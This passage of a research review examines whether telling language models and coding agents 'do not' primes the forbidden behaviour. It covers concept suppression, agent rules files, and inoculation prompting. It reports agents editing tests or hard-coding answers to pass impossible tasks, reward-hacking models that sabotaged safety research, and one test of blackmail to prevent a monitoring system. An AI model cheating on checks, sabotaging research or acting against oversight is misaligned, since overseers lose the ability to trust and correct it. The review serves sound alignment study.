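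The results for the unrelated ban undermine the idea that a forbidden concept leaks into the text because the prompt named it. "Do not mention flowers" brought the text closer to white bears than "Do not mention white bear" did. In matched pairs, the similarity score was 0.0115 lower with the ban on the concept than with the unrelated ban, and the confidence interval excludes zero. Prohibitions in general seem to raise the score, and the paper doesn't explain why.

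The missing responses complicate this comparison. Ramnauth and Scassellati dropped responses that used a forbidden concept outright, but kept such responses under the unrelated ban. If the 33 missing responses to bans by name were as close to the concept as the average response to a request, restoring them would give

(375 × 0.284 + 33 × 0.395) / 408 ≈ 0.293

That is still no higher than the 0.299 for the unrelated ban.

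If all 33 responses are missing because they contained the concept, the same counts imply a failure rate of about 8% for bans by name, rather than the reported zero, and about 7% for bans by description. The model used the concept in 10% of responses when the prompt didn't mention it, so the bans may have achieved very little in this test, which would be under-suppression rather than priming.

### Whether a trace inside the model reaches the answer

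Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to keep track of a forbidden concept to avoid it. They do not claim that the internal traces cause failures, and they note that they cannot tell from their data whether a trace helps the model comply or merely accompanies compliance. The Taboo experiment is relevant because pushing Gemma's activations away from the forbidden words was far less effective than listing them in the prompt. Correct processing inside a model also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since Zhou and colleagues found components that process negation correctly in open models that often get questions involving negation wrong.

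Several other experiments measure the model's activations while it writes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Even when told not to think about the word, most of the models represented it more strongly than unrelated words, though less strongly than when told to think about it. Lindsey did not test a prompt that left the word out.

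*Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* (2026) adds that version. A second model translated Gemma's activations into short descriptions, and GPT-4.1 scored how clearly each one referred to the concept, from 0 to 100. The average score was 54.4 when Gemma was told to think about the concept, 1.2 when it was told not to, and 0.04 when the concept wasn't mentioned. Gemma's written output also followed the instruction. When asked to copy a sentence while thinking about a concept, it failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 cases, mostly because it worked the concept in. When told not to think about the concept, it failed in only four cases, all with sentences that already contained the concept. For example, when told not to think about plastic, it replaced "bubble wrap" with "cushioning air pockets".

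These results suggest that much of what the probes found in Ramnauth and Scassellati's study came from the prompt. Other open models behave much like Gemma. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* (2026) tested 14 of them, with 0.3 to 235 billion weights, and found that "don't think" usually left the concept near the level of unrelated concepts, often slightly above it. In some of these models, the trace left by "think" was strongest in the final layers, just before the output, but the Qwen and Gemma models still gave a high probability to the correct sentence. Lindsey found that in Claude Opus 4.1 the trace faded by the last layer and had effectively no influence on the output.

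Claude models seem to retain more of a forbidden concept than Gemma does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a method that lists the words an activation tends to make a model say, immediately or later. They had Claude models copy an unrelated sentence and checked whether a target concept reached the top of that list. It almost never did when the prompt left the concept out, but it often did when the prompt said "do not think about" it, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to the white bear. A prompt that mentioned the concept without any instruction had about the same effect, so the mention alone is enough to explain why the concept appeared.

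All of these copying tasks prescribe every word of the answer, so the model has little opportunity to mention a concept by accident. They show that a concept can be active inside a model without appearing in its output, but not how often this happens when the model chooses its own words.

The wording of the instruction also mattered in Claude. When Gurnee and colleagues told the models that the concept was "irrelevant to this task", it appeared much less often than when they only mentioned it. This wording had no such advantage over "don't think" in the 14 open models, although *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* measured the concept differently.

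## Rules that say "do not" for assistants and agents

A company that runs an assistant writes rules for it in the system prompt, a text the model receives before the user's first message. Programmers write rules for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands over many steps, in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent typically reads at the start of each session. Many of these rules are prohibitions, such as "do not reveal customer data" or "do not edit the tests". The model has to follow them for far longer than it takes to give a one-word answer, and doing so can make its main task harder.

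Prompting guides often recommend "do X" over "do not do Y". Few experiments have tested this advice, and the closest ones test something slightly different.

### Negated questions and larger models

Much of the doubt about whether models follow "not" goes back to a 2022 study, *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2023). The researchers gave language models nine tasks, each in its original form and in a negated form that asks for the opposite. They tested OPT and GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, models that saw a few worked examples first, and models fine-tuned on negated prompts. In every group, the larger models did worse on the negated prompts, which was surprising because larger models usually do better.

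A model that ignores negation would produce this pattern. Suppose each question offers two endings to a story, and the negated version asks for the wrong one. A small model that picks the right ending 60% of the time, negated or not, scores 60% on the original and 40% on the negated version. A larger model that picks it 90% of the time scores 90% and 10%. The larger model's negated score is lower because it is better at identifying the right ending, not because it handles "not" any worse. The average of the two scores is a fairer measure, since it is 50% for both models. On that average, Jang and colleagues still found a very large gap between the models and people.

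Newer models still make mistakes with negation, but size predicts those mistakes less well than it used to. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) found that within a family of models, accuracy depended more on how much attention a model gave to the negation words than on its size. Prompts that warned the model about negation or gave it a suitable persona raised overall accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, but by up to 25 points on one kind of negated question. Yoon and colleagues' experiment showed that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna still answer many negated questions as if the "not" were missing.

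These tests measure comprehension and have no omission baseline, because removing the "not" changes the question. A standing rule such as "do not use this library" is easier to understand than a question that asks for a wrong answer, so the difficulty of following it may have another cause.

### Rules that go against a model's habits

One possible reason models break rules is that the rules go against their default behavior. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each and used a program to check whether the finished code followed them. Before the experiment, Tang marked two of the six rules in each task as counter-intuitive, meaning that the model would probably do something else by default. In 247 runs, models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the counter-intuitive ones, a gap of 9.3 percentage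 points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 11.8).

Two rules account for 36 of the 46 violations of counter-intuitive rules. Both concern the styling of web pages, and models broke one in 17 of 21 runs and the other in 19 of 21. Models broke the remaining counter-intuitive rules in about 2% of checks (10 of 452). The rule with 17 violations may have been impossible to follow, because it required CSS Modules, which keep styles in a separate file, while another rule for the same task required all the code to be in one file.

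In a smaller follow-up, Tang gave Claude Opus eight bans on common programming tools, most with a permitted alternative, such as "no pathlib (use os.path)". The model obeyed seven in every run. It broke the eighth, a ban on the Python library urllib, in all nine runs. It used the permitted alternative to fetch web pages, but called a urllib function to split web addresses into their parts. The ban covered the whole library, but the model seems to have applied it only to the part that fetches pages.

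The results resemble Rana's, in which bans failed most often on words that the model was likely to use anyway. The experiment did not test any rule both as "use X" and as "do not use Y", so the results don't confirm Tang's suggestion that the first form appears easier for models. The full CSS Modules rule even combined the two forms, with an instruction to use CSS Modules and not to use Tailwind, a rival styling tool.

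Tang tested rules written in full sentences, in shorter sentences, and as compressed tags such as "[!Y]NO_TW" for "no Tailwind". Compliance was 97.0%, 96.3% and 97.2%, respectively, so shortening a prohibition to a few characters made no detectable difference.

### Testing "do X" against "do not do Y"

*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to use positive targets for most purposes and prohibitions for hard boundaries, such as not running destructive commands. It suggests replacing "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullets of under twenty words each, followed by "No preamble. No summary." The replacement is probably better, but it is also much more specific and ends with two prohibitions, so the positive phrasing may have little to do with any improvement.

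A proper test keeps the requirement the same and changes only the wording. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, came close to this with current agents. They took 86 programming tasks from 10 software projects and added one rule to the end of each project's rules file. The rule required a short comment, "# @tracked", under the first line of every Python function that the agent wrote or changed. Each agent attempted each task three times with each wording. The table shows how often every function in a session had the comment:

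| Model | "Add the comment…" | "If you add or modify a function, add the comment…" | "Never add or modify a function without the comment…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Sonnet 5 followed the prohibition far less often than the plain request. For Opus 5, the difference of about 7 points between the two was not statistically significant, and the model followed the prohibition more often than the "if" version, which contains no negation. The other two models rarely followed the rule in any form. Adding a reason to the plain request raised gpt-oss-120b's compliance to 20.4% but lowered Sonnet 5's to 49.4%, so other features of the wording matter too. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each type, and another prohibition might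 have done better.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, used more wordings and more models, though on simpler tasks. They asked up to 13 models 100 short questions and attached a requirement to each, for example "Answer using exactly eight words". The negative versions included "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" and "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". Depending on the requirement, these compliance rates come from six or eleven models:

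| Requirement | Positive | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact number of words | 49.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% |
| A given keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Only valid JSON, a data format, with the right fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The positive wording did best in the first three rows and worst in the last. In the keyword test, the seven models left the keyword out of 23% of their answers under the positive wording and 59% under "avoid". The negative wording may have misled them into treating an instruction about how often to use the word as a ban on it.

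Other comparisons show that negation can't be the whole explanation. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the positive instruction, at 50.1%. In a separate test with nine models, the positive instruction scored 54.9%, but another positive sentence, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", scored only 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for "avoid". Zhan and colleagues conclude that length, word order and other features of a sentence also contribute. People had little trouble with the six original wordings for exact counts. For each one, at least 90% of the judgements by five annotators were that it meant exactly N words.

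Both experiments take something the model should do and rephrase it as a prohibition. Their results give good reason to write "add a comment" rather than "never change a function without adding a comment". But the common advice to phrase rules positively is about the opposite case, in which someone wants to prevent something and looks for a positive way to say it. Often there is no exact equivalent. "Do not delete the database" rules out one action and permits all others, and no short list of permitted actions means the same thing. Neither experiment compares a natural prohibition like this with a positive substitute, so there is little evidence for the advice.

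*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends prohibitions over positive instructions. The researchers gave the agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, a file of 18 rules and had it fix real software bugs. They then removed one rule at a time and measured how many of 35 bugs the agent still fixed. For seven of the rules, removal changed the success rate by more than 5 percentage points. The three that had helped were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and the four that had hurt were all positive instructions, such as "follow the existing code style".

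If polarity made no difference, the chance that the three helpful rules would be exactly the three prohibitions is 1/35, or about 0.029, because there are 35 ways to choose three rules from seven. That probability depends on the 5-point threshold and rises to 0.25 with a threshold of 10 points. The rules also differ in content, and the success rate doesn't show whether the agent followed them. A ban on unrelated changes might help because the bug fixes were small, and a positive instruction to make only small changes might help just as much.

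Another result from the same study makes it harder to attribute improvements to the wording of individual rules. On a set of 58 bugs, the agent fixed 50.0% with no rules file and 63.8% with either a carefully chosen file or files picked at random from other people's projects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having any rules file prompts the agent to work more carefully, though none of the individual improvements over no file was statistically significant.

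### Telling an agent not to cheat

Obeying the rules so far interferes little with the model's task, but an agent that obeys a ban on cheating may fail its task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes this conflict unavoidable by altering the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. For instance, the description might say that a function returns 4 for a given input, while the test passes only if it returns 5. An agent that follows the description cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating. An agent can cheat by editing the tests or by writing code that returns the wrong answer needed to pass, but only in the cases the tests cover.

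Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on one set of tasks. All four included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". With either of the two loosest prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks. The strictest prompt also told the model to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, and not to shape its code to pass them. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of tasks and o3 on 33%. Strict wording helped much less on larger tasks adapted from real software projects, where GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 55% to 50%.

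Every prompt banned editing the tests, so these figures don't measure the ban's effect. They show that the rest of the instruction mattered a great deal, particularly a clear statement of what to do when the agent can't succeed honestly. Zhong and colleagues tested this further by letting the agent end the task and flag it for a person. In the larger tasks with two contradictory tests, this option cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

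Anthropic has compared the same tasks with and without an instruction against cheating, which supplies the omission baseline. The online notes *Reward Hacking* give the rates from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Some tasks were impossible coding problems, and others required the model to operate a computer through its graphical interface to do something that could not be done:

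| Model and task | Cheating without the instruction | Cheating with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction reduced cheating in three of the four comparisons, but Mythos Preview still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems. In the remaining comparison, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction, by 7.6 percentage points. Priming could cause such a rise, but a rise of this size is weak evidence unless it comes from a large number of tasks. With 100 tasks in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview cheated less with the instruction on the same kind of task.

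Later models may obey explicit constraints more reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore them. The comparison is between models that were all under constraints, so it does not measure how much each constraint changed their behaviour.

These results all concern prohibitions given to a model that is already trained. Developers can also put prohibitions in the prompt during training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that doing so delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it.

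### Misunderstanding, losing or disregarding a rule

An agent that breaks a rule may have misunderstood it, as Claude Opus perhaps did with the ban on urllib. It may also have understood the rule but lost track of it as the conversation grew, or it may have the rule available and act against it anyway. Any of these can cause the same violation, and each has a different remedy.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, looked for rules that fade. Models investigated a simulated server failure over as many as 25 turns. At turn 2 they read a file with three requirements and five prohibitions, and at the end they wrote a detailed report on the incident. Gamage varied the number of turns before the report and checked which rules it followed. These are the compliance rates for two of the models in the version without extra material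 in the prompt, with 30 trials for each figure:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100% | 100% | 47% | 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 53% | 100% | 93% |
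| No headings | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| No first person | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that compliance with prohibitions decays while compliance with requirements persists, but the results only partly support this. Both models' compliance with the ban on bullet points fell sharply, and Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks fell considerably. But the models followed most of the other prohibitions almost perfectly, and Qwen followed one of the requirements less than half the time from the start. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules in every trial of this version.

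The content of the rules may explain much of the difference. Bullet points suit a long incident report, and the experiment had no version without the ban, so we can't tell how many the models would have used anyway. Requirements also have an advantage in a conversation, because an agent that has begun several replies with "STATUS:" can copy its own earlier text, while a reply without bullet points gives it nothing to copy. A single reply that does contain them may lead to more. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of earlier replies from a loss of attention to the rules.

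The experiment also doesn't establish that the models had lost the ban. Mistral was already breaking it in 27% of trials at turn 5. Asking the model to state its rules after a violation would help test this, because a model that can recite the ban on bullet points while using them hasn't lost it in any simple sense. Gamage recommends repeating the rules before they fade, but none of the three versions of the experiment repeated them.

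ImpossibleBench has better evidence of models breaking rules they could follow. "Do not modify the tests" is hard to misunderstand, yet when Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the software-project tasks with contradictory tests, they mostly did it by modifying the tests. GPT-5 cheated far less once it had the option to flag a faulty task. It could use that option only if it had noticed the fault, so it had probably recognised the conflict in most of those tasks.

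Tang similarly describes models that state a rule correctly in their plan and then break it in the code. The evidence for this is weaker, because some of it came from runs that Tang later discarded when a technical fault was found to have produced identical files. In the valid runs, models acting as auditors were too lenient about rule violations in 29 cases and too strict in 11.

### Rules that software can enforce

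Developers can sometimes prevent a violation without relying on the agent to obey. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved more of the agents' performance. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code to fit the tests.

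*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a written rules file with a gate, a program that blocks forbidden actions. Agents tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of 90 steps. All five attempts came from one agent, and the gate blocked them all. There were too few attempts to show much about whether the written rules prevented any. In the wider study of four agents, the file lowered the score of OpenAI's Codex CLI on hidden tests of its code by a third. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

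## Training language models with the unwanted behaviour named

Developers can also name an unwanted topic or behaviour in a model's training examples. Some train the model on conversations in which a chatbot obeys instructions to avoid something, so that the model learns to obey such instructions too. Others use inoculation prompting, which means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't show it later, when nobody asks for it.

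### Teaching a model to avoid a topic on request

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to avoid any topic forbidden in its system prompt. They call the forbidden topic the Pink Elephant and a permitted alternative the Grey Elephant. In their example, a chatbot that advises on British universities must not bring up American ones. They trained one model on many topics because training a separate model for every forbidden topic would cost too much.

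GPT-4 produced about 2,500 pairs of competing things, such as Nike and Adidas. A second model, StableBeluga2-70B, then planned and wrote conversations that begin with the permitted topic in a pair and drift until the chatbot mentions the forbidden one. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to return to the permitted topic. Filters then removed conversations in which the forbidden topic came up too early, was missing from the original last reply or survived the revision, leaving 162,000 conversations.

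Each conversation now had two possible endings that differ mainly in whether they mention the forbidden topic. Similar methods ask a model or a person to rank answers. Direct Principle Feedback skips the ranking and treats the revised reply as the better one. Castricato and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −log σ( *β* · [ log (π(revised) / π₀(revised)) − log (π(original) / π₀(original)) ] )

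Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ is the logistic function introduced earlier. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the revised reply four times as likely and the original a quarter as likely, the bracket becomes log 16, and with the researchers' *β* of 0.5 the loss falls to 0.22. They chose a fairly large *β* to keep the model close to its starting point in other respects.

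They tested the models on topic pairs that did not occur in training, with GPT-4 judging whether each reply mentioned the forbidden topic:

| Model | No instruction about the topic | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
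| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The omission baseline (middle column) hardly changed. The training therefore taught the models to follow the instruction, not to avoid these topics in general, which would have been closer to removing knowledge. Scores on general benchmarks also changed little.

The paper's introduction states that naming a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt forbids it. The table shows such a rise only for the untrained 7B model, and it is only 3 percentage points. Even that rise may reflect how replies were scored, because the judge counted any direct or indirect mention. A reply such as "I'm not allowed to discuss American universities" could count as a failure, and the untrained models sometimes answered the question and then apologised in this way. The instruction also told the models what to discuss instead, so the results don't show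 how well a prohibition alone would have worked.

The two OpenHermes models derive from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. GPT-4, without the special training, did slightly better than either. Smaller models have since caught up on similar tasks. In the Taboo experiment, Gemma 3 4B almost always avoided the forbidden words with no extra training.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting addresses a different problem, in which the training examples contain something the developers don't want the model to learn. Two groups described it in October 2025, in papers that share a main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. The researchers then repeated the training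 with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. When they tested this model without the system prompt, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they trained with a prompt about capitals instead, the model almost never used capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

The method has also been used against a more serious problem, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can start giving harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this, while the model still learned to write insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, in three models with 6.9 billion weights, a strongly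 worded inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% and worked better than placebo prompts with no request for bad behaviour.

In the other October paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that passed the one visible test but did not solve the problem. The training prompts included instructions asking for exactly this kind of code. At test time, the model wrote more correct solutions than one trained without the instructions. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it also wrote more correct solutions than the original model, although none of the solutions it had trained on solved the problem. Unrelated instructions, including "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse.

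### Why a request might protect a model

Tan and colleagues suggest that requesting the unwanted behaviour in the prompt makes it less surprising, which leaves the model less to learn. The training loss for each example is −log *P*(answer | prompt). If the model has to choose between Spanish and English, the push towards Spanish is proportional to 1 − *P*(Spanish). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the request and 90% of the time with it. Then 1 − *P*(Spanish) is 0.99 without the request and 0.10 with it. Most of the remaining learning goes into writing in capitals, which the prompt does not request.

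One prediction is that a prompt should protect better if it brings out the behaviour more strongly before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. The fifth fits the prediction less well, because none of their prompts made the original Qwen2-7B cheat, yet the same prompts worked well in training. The prompts might have made cheating somewhat more likely without any cheats appearing in the samples, but even then, visible behaviour is an imperfect guide to how well a prompt will protect.

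Tan and colleagues also taught a model that "You are Bob" means it should answer in Spanish. They could then use "You are Bob" in place of an explicit request for Spanish, with similar results. The effect was weaker when they did the same with "You are Alice" and capital letters.

In a comment on the post *Inoculation prompting*, someone who worked on the project suggests that the prompt could ask for behaviour worse than anything in the training data, so that training creates no pressure to strengthen the model's tendency to cheat. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the benefit has little to do with what the prompt asks for. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the model can learn to show a trait only when that sentence is present, so removing it may hide the trait whatever the sentence means. Varying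 the wording of the prompt reduced this effect.

### Traits that return when a prompt names them

A trait hidden by inoculation can come back when the inoculation prompt is restored. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 harmless personal answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions using that format. The researchers then trained ten inoculated models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The inoculation failed in one model, which they set aside. The other nine almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored.

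The opposite instruction also brought the persona back. With "Never adopt any unexpected characters" in the system prompt, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates. The prohibition therefore primed the behaviour, compared with omitting the instruction. However, these models had learned to associate similar words with the behaviour, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" had a similar effect, with rates from 0% in some models to 90% in others. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording restored the persona.

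The problem was smaller when a model trained on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that asked for them, and then tested it on unrelated questions. With the training prompt restored, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training data and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. When GPT-4.1 had written the data, a prompt asking for right answers to trivia produced no misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. In an experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.1% of answers were misaligned under the restored prompt, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning.

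Small changes of wording can also greatly weaken inoculation. Wichers and colleagues reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems by adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked it to. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a rebuilt version of the same kind of maths task, inoculation suppressed agreement but the models rarely corrected the user's mistake.

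*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a proposed safeguard that adds a password to the training request. Developers can then block the password once the model is in use, so users cannot recreate the prompt exactly.

### Forbidding and permitting cheating during reinforcement learning

These experiments used training examples fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the program has a loophole, the model may learn reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task.

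Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable did not stop them from doing it, but it reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has since used this technique, inoculation prompting, in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

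Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems modelled on ImpossibleBench, which the model could pass only by cheating. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Those trained without permission to cheat became more misaligned on tests such as one that gave them a chance to blackmail someone to prevent the use of a monitoring system. Those trained with a prompt saying that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" cheated just as much, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

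Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no measurable benefit in a replication at the UK AI Security Institute. A reader of their post pointed out that the prompt "please hack" gave the highest average misalignment, but the rates were low and the error bars wide.

Permission to cheat also does less to prevent cheating itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a countermeasure cheated in 49.8% of cases under the training prompt. Inoculated models cheated in 23 to 45% of cases, depending on the test prompt.

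Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, compared prohibitions with inoculation directly. In their task, the model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the numbers, the target or the test. They began with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for which about 1.2% of the earlier training data were examples of cheating. After reinforcement learning with no countermeasure, it cheated in 96% of cases.

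Two prohibitions, an inoculation prompt and a penalty for detected cheating each kept the cheating rate below 20%, but the prohibitions severely damaged honest performance. The share of problems that the model solved correctly fell to zero with the stricter prohibition and settled near 40% with the milder one. With inoculation, honest performance fell early in training and then partly recovered, while with penalties it recovered and kept improving. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning began gave the best honest performance, about 78%. Khalifa and colleagues did not measure wider misalignment, so their experiment cannot show whether prohibiting or permitting cheating is safer in that respect.

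### What a broken prohibition might teach

Prohibiting a cheat has an advantage in reinforcement learning, because training can't reward a cheat that the model never tries. But if the model cheats anyway and gets a high score, training rewards it for violating its instructions, whereas the same answer would have followed instructions that permitted cheating. Each such reward may strengthen a general tendency to disregard instructions, or the model's association between its own behaviour and wrongdoing.

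Rare violations can have a large influence. Jose and Stastny and Khalifa and colleagues used a training method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem. In its standard form, the method weights each answer by

*A* = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the tests are wrong, so that only cheats earn a reward of 1 and honest answers earn 0. If a permission leads the model to cheat in 8 of 16 answers, each cheat has a weight of 1. If the model cheats in only one of 16 answers under a prohibition, that cheat has a weight of about 3.9. The total push towards cheating is still smaller under the prohibition, 3.9 against 8, and there is none if the model never cheats. A prohibition can therefore delay cheating for a long time, as in the study of multi-agent coding systems mentioned earlier, but training can then strongly reinforce the first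 successful violations.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a method called recontextualization, in which the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, which keeps violations rare. Training then pairs those answers with a prompt that permits misbehaviour, so any remaining violations no longer count as disobedience. The models learned to resist misbehaviour even when the prompt allowed it.

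Broken prohibitions may teach disobedience, but there are other explanations. If models learn more from behaviour that surprises them, a prohibition is harmful only because it makes cheating less likely beforehand, which leaves more to learn. If Riché and Warncke's explanation is right, the model may just associate its behaviour with the training prompt, and any fixed sentence in that prompt could hide some of the behaviour.

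Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments is hard to reconcile with simple versions of the first two explanations. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged, and learned to cheat sooner. Yet it ended up more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without the documents or a permission. Making cheating more likely and apparently acceptable was therefore not enough to reduce misalignment. A permission in the prompt differs because testers can remove it afterwards, as Riché and Warncke's explanation requires. But that explanation alone doesn't account for the poor results of placebo prompts. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened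 an existing association between hacking and misalignment.

A cleaner test would train the same model four separate times, with prompts that forbid cheating, permit it, don't mention it, or forbid something unrelated. The runs would need similar numbers of rewarded cheats, because otherwise differences in misalignment might only reflect how much each model had cheated. If breaking a prohibition teaches disobedience, the model trained with the ban on cheating should also break unrelated rules more often, such as formatting instructions. If the cause is that the prompt made the rewarded cheating surprising, a prompt that makes cheating equally unlikely without forbidding it, perhaps with a claim that the tests catch every cheat, should cause as much misalignment. If the misbehaviour is tied to the wording of the training prompt, it should return when testers restore that prompt, and varying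 the wording during training should remove much of the difference between the runs.

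## Image prompts that say "no" or "without"

Image generators follow prohibitions less reliably than recent language models do. When a user asks for "a desk without a lamp", many draw the lamp. Two large benchmarks from late 2026 measure this failure, but neither compares the negated prompt with one that never mentions the lamp, so they can't show whether naming the lamp makes it more likely to appear. Two other studies from 2026 made that comparison, and both found that open models drew the unwanted thing more often when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt didn't mention it.

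### Pairing each negated prompt with its positive counterpart

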